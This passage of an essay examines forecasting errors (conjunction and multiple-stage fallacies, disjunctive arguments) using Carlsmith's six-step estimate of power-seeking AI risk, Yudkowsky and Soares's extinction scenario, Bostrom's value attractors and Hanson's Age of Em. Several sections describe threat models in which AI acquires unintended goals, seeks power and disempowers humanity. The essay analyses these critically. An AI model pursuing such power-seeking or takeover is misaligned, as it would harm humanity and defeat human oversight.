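Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, connected this to a more general finding that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance, they all happen only 48% of the time. If each has a 10% chance instead, at least one happens 52% of the time.

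### Yudkowsky's remedies

In his 2008 post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he advised forecasters to ask whether each outcome is allowed or prohibited, although he admitted that picturing specific outcomes can itself bias them.

He also preferred disjunctive arguments, in which any one of several separate routes is enough to reach the conclusion. A prosecutor could argue that the accused is guilty whether he killed his colleague to hide a theft, out of jealousy, or to avenge a lost promotion. Listing alternatives makes a speaker sound unsure, and Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter quotes the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who noticed that lawyers avoid such arguments in their closing speeches even though "either this or that" is much more probable than "this and that".

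Having several routes to an outcome helps less than it seems to if the routes depend on a shared assumption. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each give a 66% chance that at least one works. If all three instead rely on one assumption that is 50% likely, and each has an independent 60% chance when that assumption is true, each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to 47%.

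Yudkowsky also checked whether an argument, once he had worked through its details, could be shortened to fit on a T-shirt. In one slogan, he asks what happens to the steady doubling of computing power once computers do the research. In another, he notes that humans have only four times a chimpanzee's brain volume, and asks the reader to imagine an AI suddenly getting a thousand times as much power. He didn't find the slogans convincing by themselves, but he thought an argument that could be shortened this way probably didn't need all of its details to be true at once.

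This check can miss unstated assumptions. A short argument can depend on as many conditions as a long one, and they are harder to see. For example, the slogan about computers doing research holds only if research is limited by thinking rather than by money, experiments or the time it takes to build factories.

### Three tests of confidence

The same post describes three tests that Yudkowsky used to decide how strong his predictions were:

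1. He asked what he thought he knew and why.
2. He asked how worried he was about having to write an excuse if the prediction failed. If he wasn't worried, he evidently believed it as an ordinary fact and not just as a position to defend.
3. He imagined nature answering his clever analysis with "So what?" and asked how indignant he would be. Strong indignation meant that he must have an extremely strong argument, and he should be able to say what it was.

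He gave negative interest on loans as one example for the third test, a somewhat weaker one than news that Mars had started orbiting the Sun in squares.

The reader who replied that banks had already charged negative interest linked to a New York Times markets report of 10 December 2008. A clearer case came in August 2019, when Jyske Bank, Denmark's third-largest, offered ten-year mortgages at a fixed rate of −0.5%. DW's *European lenders turning banking on its head* (2019) called it the world's first negative-interest mortgage. *Need a cheap mortgage rate?* (Tidey, 2019) explained that borrowers still made monthly payments, but their debt fell by more than they paid. The rate excluded fees, according to South China Morning Post's *Bank in Denmark will pay you to take out a mortgage*.

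Experts found this as strange as Yudkowsky would have. Business Insider reported that Mikkel Høegh, a housing economist at Jyske Bank, told Danish television that a few months earlier "we would have said that this would not be possible". But short-term Danish mortgage bonds had already carried negative rates since May, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Danish bank is offering mortgages with a negative interest rate* (2019).

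In Denmark, the investors who funded negative-interest mortgages took the loss, while the bank kept a margin of 0.3% plus fees. The investors accepted this because they feared losing even more elsewhere, according to Fortune (2019). The obvious argument that no lender would pay people to take its money holds only if lenders always have a safe place to keep their money for free.

Yudkowsky's second and third tests measure how sure a person feels. Only asking why he thinks he knows something can reveal a missing condition of this kind, and even then he may not find it. Høegh's remark suggests that people inside the bank hadn't found it either. The failure of one offhand example doesn't discredit the tests, and Mars still follows its elliptical orbit. But most forecasts about a future society resemble the forecast about loans. Interest rates depend on what people find worth doing in circumstances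 that can change, while orbits follow from physical laws.

Indignation also depends on how long a period a person imagines. Yudkowsky pictured waking up one morning to the news. If negative interest had a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving on any given day, he would have been right to be amazed on the day it arrived. But about 3,900 days passed between his post and the Danish mortgages, so the chance that it would arrive during that time would have been 32%.

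### The opposite error

Multiplying probabilities can also make almost any outcome look very unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied that he had at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

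*Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses Silver's forecast to explain what can go wrong when someone multiplies a long list of guesses:

- The forecaster doesn't update enough on the earlier stages. A candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than he looked beforehand.
- Some stages turn out to be unnecessary. Trump collected enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention.
- People are reluctant to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, so adding stages lowers the answer whatever the question is. Someone who wants a low answer can simply list more of them.

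A hypothetical example shows how much this updating matters. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then 50%, as Silver allowed. His chance of passing all six is 8%, which is higher than if the stages were independent, because a candidate who passes one stage is more likely to pass the others. After he has passed four, the probability that he is a strong candidate rises to 69%, and his chance of passing the last two is 68%. A low forecast in August was therefore defensible, but it was a mistake to treat the later stages as independent 50% chances.

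Yudkowsky thinks nobody should forecast this way. He has also noticed that people who know about the conjunction fallacy may be especially easy to persuade with a long list of stages.

The argument matters for forecasts about AI because Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

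| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that outdoes the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
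| They permanently take power away from nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 5%. Carlsmith treated this as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without every step, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

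Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thought the number of steps in Carlsmith's argument had largely produced its answer. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that anyone trying to sound reasonably uncertain gives each step about 50%, which pushes the answer towards 1 in 64 with six steps and 1 in 8 with three. His own quick guesses gave 77% with a three-step version of the argument and 69% with six steps, so the number of steps affected his answer even though he was watching for the problem.

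Soares suggested also listing the steps that lead to survival. For example, humanity survives if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and researchers are competent about safety (60%). These figures, which were examples and not his own estimates, give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if not all three conditions held. Critics can object to Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe in the same way, but he could think of few routes to catastrophe that skipped one of them.

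Carlsmith also defended breaking a claim up and multiplying the probabilities when it has many parts, as in a prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Using too few steps can hide how many things must happen for the claim to be true. If one fact affects several steps, such as Trump being a strong campaigner, Carlsmith would make that fact a separate step.

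People who expect catastrophe can also commit the multiple-stage fallacy. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, considers the argument that two dozen things will change when AIs become stronger than humans, and that safety measures are unlikely to survive all of them. If the measures have a 95% chance of surviving each change, they have a 29% chance of surviving all 24. A 90% chance overall would require about 99.6% for each change, and claiming that much confidence sounds reckless if the changes are independent. But one well-designed measure might cope with most of them, just as a well-built machine can work in many conditions. A reply to the dialogue points out that the multiplication rule is still true, and that the errors are treating optional steps as required and failing to imagine the earlier steps as having happened.

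Disjunctive arguments have a matching weakness. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that slightly overestimating the probability of each route in a long list makes any outcome look likely. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. Someone who is unwilling to go below 10% for any route, and so assigns 10% to each, gets 65%.

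### Telling the two errors apart

A forecaster should multiply by the probability of a step only if the forecast requires that step. "Every adult will live on an income paid for by a tax on AI companies" requires the tax. "Most adults will live on something other than wages" doesn't, because people could also live on shares, family money, charity or the output of state-owned machines. Suppose there are six mutually exclusive ways for the broader forecast to come true, with the tax having an 11% chance and the other five 8% each. The broader forecast then has a probability of 51%, even though each way is unlikely. A forecaster who gives the tax forecast 51% commits the conjunction fallacy, and one who gives the broader forecast 11% commits the multiple-stage fallacy.

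For each step, she can ask whether the outcome could still happen if the step failed. If it could, she needs to add the probability of the other routes. For each step the outcome does require, she can imagine reading in a newspaper that all the earlier steps have happened, and ask whether 80% still seems right. Often she would learn something from the news that makes the next step much more likely.

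A forecaster can also estimate the opposite outcome separately. Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival in Soares's example add up to 27.5%, when the total should be roughly 100%. Anyone who finds both lists of steps reasonable has left out some routes or given some steps too low a probability.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps works best when each step has a track record. The programmer Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had criticised, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He gave the example of businesses that predict how many visitors will become customers by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying the shares. He says this works a lot better than guessing the final figure. A shop can check its estimates against last month's visitors, but a forecaster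 of post-singularity society has no past singularities to check against and is therefore more exposed to both errors.

### Stories that are not forecasts

A scenario is a concrete story of how events might go, and its author may not offer it as a forecast. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which AI drives humanity extinct. They write in *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, that the story isn't a prediction and that a longer book would have explored several. They wrote it because stories can be compelling in ways that dry reasoning can't, and because they see value in trying to imagine the future concretely. They note that each choice in such a story can seem plausible while the whole path quickly becomes very unlikely. Where they could, they gave the AI more than one option, to show that the ending didn't depend on a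 single choice.

Tversky and Kahneman would have accepted part of this defence. They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set limits on its probability. Even a story with a one in a million chance of coming true can refute the claim that no path to the outcome exists. But they considered scenarios highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities, because a chain of plausible causes makes the whole story seem more probable than some of its parts.

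Yudkowsky had made a similar case in his 2006 chapter. He described a study in which business students said what they would pay for terrorism insurance on a trip to Bangkok. They offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover the flights both ways and $7.44 to cover the entire trip. They evidently valued insurance against a specific danger more than insurance against a broader one that included it. Yudkowsky worried that vivid stories would draw money towards narrow defences. He cited the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the American government was diverting resources from emergency services that could help in any disaster to guard against "movie-plot scenarios".

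Reassuring stories can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky's example was a claim that nobody needs to fear a nanotechnology war, because a United Nations commission will develop the technology first, stop it from spreading and keep control until someone builds a perfect defence. The detail makes the story comforting but less likely, because every part of it must come true.

Telling readers that a story isn't a prediction may not undo its effect. The 2006 chapter reports an experiment on a different bias, hindsight bias, in which people judged whether a city should have foreseen a flood. Among those who knew that the flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent, as did 56% of a group who were also told to avoid hindsight. A disclaimer on a scenario might work better, but this result gives little reason to rely on one.

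When Horgan asked whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky wanted to know why the cyborg was in the question. He advised Horgan to ask whether each added detail has its own support. Readers can test the book's story the same way, by removing its details one at a time and asking whether the ending still follows. The story describes one path to extinction, so to conclude that extinction is likely, readers would need a separate argument that most of the other paths lead there too.

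## Whether the end can be foreseen when the path cannot

A forecaster can give every detailed story about the future a tiny probability and still be nearly certain how things will end, if almost all the stories end the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares make this claim about superintelligence on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that an outcome is often easier to predict than the pathway because many paths lead to one destination.

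### Easy calls and hard calls

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes in full two everyday examples from the book's introduction, "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". You almost certainly won't win tomorrow's lottery, even though nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up. Similarly, an ice cube dropped into hot water will have melted after ten minutes, though nobody can calculate where each molecule will be. Yudkowsky and Soares write that in much of physics "we know where almost all paths lead".

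Quirk also searched the book for other easy calls. Some are ones people could have made in the past, such as predicting in 1975 that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens. Most of the rest are about superintelligence, including that it could defeat humanity, won't dutifully serve the people who made it, and will use the Earth in a way that leaves no survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the date and the method as hard calls.

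Their argument about survivors can be set out like this:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. Those methods don't let its makers choose its goals, and it could serve nearly any goal it might end up with better by using the Earth's matter and energy for something other than people.
3. It can take what it wants, whatever people do to stop it.
4. So nearly every path from that point leads to human extinction.

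The forecast applies only if someone builds the machine, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement to prevent that. Quirk agreed that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but was less convinced that it would decide to.

The lottery and the ice cube support different parts of this argument. The lottery forecast is an antiprediction. If human survival is like a winning ticket, the forecast depends on how to count an AI's possible goals, which is disputed. The ice cube is a better model for a positive forecast, because something drives nearly all the paths to the same end.

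### Why melting ice is an easy call

Suppose a 20-gram ice cube at 0°C goes into 200 grams of water at 80°C, and no heat is exchanged with the glass or the air. Melting the cube takes about 6,700 joules of heat. The water could give up ten times that much before it cooled to 0°C, so the cube melts and the mixture settles at about 65°C.

The molecules could in principle move in a way that kept the cube frozen. Physicists can calculate how rare such motions are from Ludwig Boltzmann's formula S = k ln W, where S is entropy, W is the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same to us, and k is about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Melting and mixing raise the entropy here by about 7.2 joules per kelvin, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of e^(7.2/k), a number with about 2 × 10²³ digits.

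The forecast depends on counting the arrangements and on assuming that they are about equally likely. Physicists have good reason for that assumption, because predictions based on it have agreed with experiments for more than a century. They can also say when the forecast would fail. If the water started at 5°C, it could give up only about 4,200 joules, and more than 7 grams of ice would remain.

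Nobody has a comparable formula or a record of earlier cases for a world with superintelligence. Quirk objected that the comparison with physics suggests the confidence people have in a law of nature, and guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares aren't quite that sure. Their book also includes an easy call that failed, when the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a fall of about 10 kilometres after her plane broke apart in 1972.

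### Technology as sand in a box

Some forecasts about technology are more like the ice cube example, in that the end is easier to predict than the path. Bostrom (2009) points out in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability doesn't always fall with time. An hour into a journey, a traveller could be in many places, but after five hours she will probably be at her destination.

He proposed a "Technological Completion Conjecture", which holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. How someone pours the sand determines where the first piles form, but anyone who keeps pouring will eventually fill the whole box.

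An end may be foreseeable even when the path to it is not, because a failed attempt rarely prevents later ones and useful knowledge tends to accumulate. Leonardo da Vinci could reasonably guess that people would fly one day, because birds showed that flight was possible. He had no way to know when, and successful aircraft did not flap their wings as he had imagined.

Bostrom allowed that the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too difficult to reach no matter how long people tried, or people might never develop it even though other research continued. Even if the conjecture is true, having a capability doesn't determine whether or how people will use it. Someone could correctly predict that surveillance of everybody will become cheap without knowing whether any government would permit it.

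### Values as destinations

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom offered a way to predict how people or machines would use their capabilities. He suggested that superintelligences or enhanced humans will have the technology to make the world fit their values, and that only a few values are likely to matter, those that many of the most influential people hold when someone creates the first superintelligence. Each defines an attractor, a state that a system approaches from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. Here that state is a world with as much as possible of whatever the value favours. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis" because once events are on course for one of these end states, they will continue until they reach it.

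Bostrom illustrated the idea in his 1997 essay with a deliberately silly story about two religions. Every civilisation like ours produces either religion A or religion B, with roughly equal probability. Whichever religion appears uses drugs and implanted electrodes to keep its followers and win converts, takes over the Earth, and then fills space with giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions praising its god. Before either religion exists, a forecaster can give each only about a 50% chance but can be nearly certain that the centrifuges will be built.

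Bostrom thought there might be few tracks because technology would let people change their desires. They would change them to fit their higher-order desires, which are desires about what to want, such as a smoker's wish not to crave cigarettes. Someone who plays golf only for fun might give it up if stimulating the brain's reward centres were much more fun. His list of possible destinations included the greatest total pleasure, the average of what people now want to want, deep conscious experience, maximum reproduction, and practical benefits such as safety and computing power. He added annihilation, which could happen whether or not anyone valued it.

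Bostrom said he was not endorsing any of these claims in particular. In 1998 he added that even someone who knew which value would prevail might be unable to work out its consequences. For example, nobody knows what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure. People might also be unable to imagine how it would feel to live in such a world.

Bostrom also recognised that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence values nobody intended. It might turn the universe into park benches, but he found it hard to see why anyone would build such a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could happen without anyone wanting it. They argue that training produces goals as a by-product, much as evolution favoured ancestors who found calories and left us with a taste for ice cream, which didn't exist then. Bostrom's method was to study the makers' values. If Yudkowsky and Soares are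 right, those values reveal little about the end state, and the forecast of extinction requires that nearly all the possible tracks end without people.

The hypothesis, like the forecast that Kasparov will win, is much stronger if one agent or group gains control. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors.

### Expansion into space

Bostrom was reasonably confident that a superintelligence would begin colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This forecast doesn't require knowing its exact values, since more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal. If his six destinations were equally likely and all except annihilation led to expansion, the forecast would have a probability of five in six.

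Astronomy provides some evidence about whether advanced civilisations expand. Bostrom cited an estimate of 10 billion habitable planets in our galaxy, and nobody has noticed colonisation spreading from any of them. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that advanced civilisations expand, and gives a 50% chance that one arose early enough for us to notice its expansion. We would certainly see nothing if civilisations don't expand, and would have a 50% chance of seeing nothing if they do. Her confidence that they expand should therefore fall from 80% to 67%. It would fall much less if she thought technological civilisations were extremely rare.

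Even with a correct forecast of expansion, we would know little about society. *The future of humanity* describes a sphere of technology that looks simple from outside, but the kinds of lives inside it, if there are any, depend on how the process began and developed. Someone could predict the sphere's size a thousand years ahead without knowing whether anyone inside it owned property or voted.

### Outcomes that physics and computation rule out

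Nielsen proposed a more modest method in the 1998 discussion, which was to rule out some possibilities by studying what the laws of physics forbid. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past. Nielsen thought this made faster-than-light signalling very unlikely for any machine, however intelligent.

Existing theories can imply limits that no one has noticed yet. In 1982 physicists noticed that quantum mechanics forbids a device that copies an unknown quantum state, and their proof used only elementary facts known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that people can learn a good deal about the limits of future technologies without knowing in detail what those technologies will be.

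Computer science sets limits too. One of Nielsen's examples was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing a circuit's output from a compressed description of the circuit. A short description can represent an enormous circuit, and computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. If each extra bit of description doubled the work, a 300-bit description could require about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A superintelligence might find shortcuts for many cases, but not for all.

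A physical limit can occasionally support a prediction about society. If Bostrom's sphere of colonies reached 100 light-years from Earth, a settlement at its edge would wait at least 200 years for an answer from Earth. A central government on Earth couldn't take part in that settlement's daily decisions. But it could still send out copies of the same AI with the same instructions, so the limit doesn't show that distant colonies would become independent.

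Bostrom later wrote that ruling out even one scenario gives the future some degree of predictability. Nielsen's method can rule out scenarios without a theory of what a superintelligence will want. But physics permits nearly every economic and political system that anyone has proposed, so the method leaves most questions about society open.

### Whether the stages can stay hidden

Critics of Yudkowsky object that forecasters who know where something is heading can usually predict some of the stages on the way. A climate scientist who predicts the average temperature in 2100 also has forecasts for 2040 and 2070, though she can't say whether it will rain next Tuesday. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes should find it next month.

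Epidemics show how this makes a forecast testable. If 1,000 people have a disease now and a forecaster expects cases to grow at a steady rate to about a million in five months, she expects them to double every half month and reach about 16,000 after two months. If there are only 2,000 by then, she should already doubt her five-month forecast.

Defenders reply that the end is sometimes easier to predict than the middle. For example, chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction, although the unstable substances that form along the way are hard even to observe. In one defender's rough figures, the Gulf Stream has a 60% chance of still flowing in 2040 and a more than 95% chance of having stopped by 2100. By these figures, the later date is more predictable, since the 2100 forecast has an entropy of at most 0.29 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for the 2040 forecast.

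Another example was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion. This shows that the middle can be less certain than the end, but the middle can still be forecast, since the atom has a 50% chance of decaying within one minute and a 97% chance within five. Anyone with a thousand such atoms could check those figures in five minutes.

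Similarly, in the ice cube example, the calculation that gives a final water temperature of 65°C also gives a temperature of about 72°C when half the cube has melted. The critics are right that someone who knows why an end is inevitable can usually work out something about the stages before it.

Yudkowsky and Soares can best reply that the stages before superintelligence might look much the same whether their theory is true or false. They describe a gap between a time when AI is too weak to kill everyone and a time when it would succeed if it tried. "Ideas and theories can only be tested before the gap," they write, but those ideas have to work after it. One person who shares some of their worries expects a fairly safe AI that does office work well to arrive before a deadly one, but people who expect no disaster would make the same intermediate forecast.

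Suppose someone gives the extinction theory a 50% chance and thinks helpful office AIs are 90% likely to appear if it is true and 95% likely if it is false. When they appear, her confidence in the theory should fall only to 49%. She would learn far more from a forecast on which the two sides disagreed. If an event were 90% likely under the theory and 30% likely under its rival, and it did not happen, her confidence should fall from 50% to 12.5%.

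Such a gap would explain why there is little decisive evidence, but it can't replace that evidence. People can be certain that ice will melt because they have seen the law work many times. Without tests of that kind, confidence in extinction has to rest on arguments about an AI's goals and powers. One critic noted that the comparison with a chess program, which people know is trying to win, takes several of these arguments for granted, since it assumes that the AI is a single agent that wants to win, that all humans play on one side, and that one side's gain is the other's loss. Winning could also mean that the AI gains more resources than people have, and people might survive that.

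Lawfare identifies three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman AI. The last question is about the path, which would determine the end if, for example, people used weaker AIs to solve the problem of goals before anyone built a superintelligence.

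### Ice, weather or a contest

In a chaotic system, small differences grow until they change what happens. If an error in a temperature reading doubled every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees would grow to nearly 13 degrees in two weeks. Climate scientists can still predict a decade's average temperature, because it combines thousands of days and physical conditions limit how much the weather can vary. Much of human history looks chaotic, since a missed train or a bullet can decide who leads a country. But human survival is a single event, and there are no other human histories to average it with.

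Other parts of history resemble a contest with several stable results. In a simple example, two powers each hold five of ten provinces. Every year one province changes hands, with each side equally likely to gain it, and a power that loses its last province never recovers. An observer can be sure from the start that one side will eventually hold all ten provinces, while giving each side only a 50% chance of winning. When one side holds eight provinces, its chance of winning is 80%.

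Even the certainty that one side will win depends on the contest having no other possible ending. Suppose that each year, before a province changes hands, the powers have a 5% chance of agreeing on a permanent border. The probability that one side ever holds everything then drops from 100% to 38%, so a forecaster who overlooked the possibility of an agreement would have been certain of an outcome that was less likely than not.

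The same problem affects forecasts over very long periods. Bostrom noted that the cumulative chance of human extinction can only rise with time, because an extinct species stays extinct. If the risk is 0.1% every year, humanity has a 63% chance of dying out within 1,000 years and will almost certainly do so within 10,000. But he also suggested that the danger might fall after a critical period, for example because people had settled other planets. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and halves every century, the chance of ever dying out is only about 18%. Whether extinction is easy to predict therefore depends on what people do in the meantime.

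Technological growth is the part of history whose end is easiest to foresee without knowing the path, since many people can make the same discovery and later generations usually keep it. Even so, Bostrom allowed that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere, much later, or through a slow series of inventions. It seems harder to foresee which values will come to dominate, because an early advantage can become permanent and several outcomes may be stable.

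Forecasts about society differ from forecasts about a melting ice cube because people can change course after hearing them. Quirk's review gives the example of people who expected nuclear war to destroy everything within a few decades. They were right about the danger but wrong about whether people could avoid it. Bostrom thought a permanent halt to technological development would be hard to achieve, because every country would have to accept it and nobody could be allowed to overturn it for tens of thousands of years. A shorter halt would be easier, and it could still change which values or safety methods were in place when someone built a superintelligence.

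## Forecasts of economic life

The advice to expect surprises warns forecasters against describing one future in detail. Hanson (2016), the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, made the fullest attempt to do so anyway in *The Age of Em*, which describes the wages, growth, working hours, cities and love lives of a society of copied human minds. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander noted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson spends two pages on how members of this society might swear. Hanson wrote the book partly to disprove the common view that nobody can say where a disruptive technology will lead.

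### A society of copied minds

An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, a company would scan the brain to record its cells and their connections, then run a model of them on a fast computer. Hanson explained the idea to Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, by comparing it to using an emulator to run an old program on a new computer. The emulator makes the new machine behave like the old one, so nobody has to know how the program works. An em would think and argue like the original person, but people could copy it as often as the hardware allowed and run it faster or slower. Hanson expects a typical em to run at about a thousand times human speed.

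He makes one large assumption, that ems are cheap, and repeatedly applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to it. To keep the analysis manageable, he also assumes that markets are competitive, regulation is light, and engineers can make only minor changes to an em's mind. He describes the settled society instead of the transition to it because a settled society is easier to analyse. He told Fitch that simplifying in this way is like looking for lost keys under a lamppost. He also assumes that people will keep doing things they do today that nobody can fully explain, such as swearing.

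If renting the hardware for one em costs $1 an hour and an em programmer earns $10, anyone who runs another copy of her gains $9 an hour. People therefore keep making copies until competition pushes the wage down close to $1. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost once ems copied from about 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers have found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds.

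Ems would therefore be poor, and might work what feels to them like 12 hours a day. But virtual luxuries would cost little, and ems would never go hungry or fall ill. Short-lived copies would do most of the work. Employers would create them at the start of a working day and end or retire them when it is over. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well one night, after which every shift starts with a new copy of the rested surgeon.

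Most ordinary humans could not earn wages in this economy, but humans would own most of it at the start and could live on their investments. An investment of $1,000 that grew as fast as an economy doubling every month would be worth about $4.1 million after a year. Hanson wrote that people with no assets would probably starve unless charity, a government or theft supported them.

### How sure Hanson is

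Hanson gave his exact scenario a chance of much less than one in a thousand and made his claim about a large group of similar scenarios, so he didn't commit the conjunction fallacy. In *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg quotes him as expecting the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. If both figures were exact, and the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, the assumptions would have a probability of 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. Hanson later raised the overall figure to 80%.

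These numbers are hard to check because nobody has defined "usefully informed". If ems arrive and earn very little, but live scattered across the countryside instead of in a few dense cities, supporters and critics could disagree about whether the book counts as a success.

Hanson has sometimes appeared more confident in print than he was. His last draft of a 2008 article for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* said that our grandchildren's economy "may follow" a change as dramatic as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The printed version said "I expect it to follow" a change more dramatic than either. Hanson called the printed wording a bit too bold.

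To show that long-range forecasts can succeed, Hanson cited the engineer John Watkins, who made predictions in 1900 about life a century later. Scott Alexander checked 28 of them on Slate Star Codex and judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that could send pictures around the world, but he also expected strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander thought the mistake about the alphabet should worry Hanson, because he also tends to assume that people will abandon inefficient customs.

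### Whose minds employers would copy

Sandberg suggested looking for the smallest change in Hanson's assumptions that would radically change the outcome. One candidate comes from the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, who argued on Econlib in 2016 that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson often predicts what ems will do from what people do today, and those predictions would fail if ems came from such an unusual group. In a later Econlib post, Caplan estimated that at least 90% of the book's details would then be wrong. He ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile of social science professors for accuracy, but at the 99th for number of forecasts.

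Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of *The Age of Em*. In *Hanson's Predictions*, posted on Bet On It, Caplan reported that he now leaned towards judging the book 80% wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 23 quotations in Caplan's test and set aside four, mostly because he thought Caplan had misread them or was arguing about a word. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted 7 and rejected 12, or 63%. Six of the rejections came from his belief that ems would be robot-like. Without that belief, he would have rejected just under a third of the 19.

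One premise therefore accounted for half of the disagreements. The book's many details are not independent guesses, because when a premise is wrong, the details that depend on it are wrong too.

Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were not remotely robot-like. He said he had found no research suggesting that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs, and asked Caplan for citations. Caplan had also asked why owners wouldn't torture ems to make them work harder. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson answered that threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour, and that the world's most productive people have very different motives.

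Alexander also worried that employers would adjust ems' minds with something like permanent stimulants, until the ems could think only about their task. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that human habits often make people more productive. Breaks help even motivated workers, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people maintain relationships. He limited this claim to the early em era. One of his readers pointed out that employers would always prefer an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power, so competition might gradually remove any habit that didn't add enough productivity to justify the computing power it used.

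Alexander also doubted that ems would come before other kinds of AI. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their fields had come in 20 years, and they said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At 5% every 20 years, reaching human ability would take 400 years. Alexander objected that Hanson was ignoring surveys of hundreds of AI researchers while accepting a few enthusiasts' word that brain scanning would be ready in about a century. He added that engineers rarely begin by copying biology. Car makers, for example, built combustion engines instead of artificial muscles. Hanson replied that he claimed less expertise on whether ems would come first than on what would happen if they did. Alexander's objection looks stronger now than it did in 2016, since AI has advanced a long way without anyone copying a human brain.

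### An economy that doubles every month

For most of the book Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, and he supports this with two arguments. One is historical. MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* reports his view that the three most disruptive transitions so far were the arrival of humans, farming and industry. In rounded figures from his earlier work, the human economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people were foragers and about every 900 years when they were farmers. It now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster again with industry. A third jump of similar size would give a doubling time between

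- 15 years ÷ 250 = about three weeks, and
- 15 years ÷ 60 = three months.

Hanson's other argument is that ems would let labour grow as fast as machinery. Factories today need about one to three months to make machines worth as much as the ones they contain. The economy grows far more slowly, partly because factories can't make workers, who take some 20 years to grow up and train. If the workers are ems, factories can make the computers they run on.

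Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's craziest claim. He expected hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources, and wrote on Econlib that the world economy will never double in a year, whatever happens with AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments which bottleneck could not be doubled in a year with any amount of technology. Hanson replied that someone could have used Caplan's argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry.

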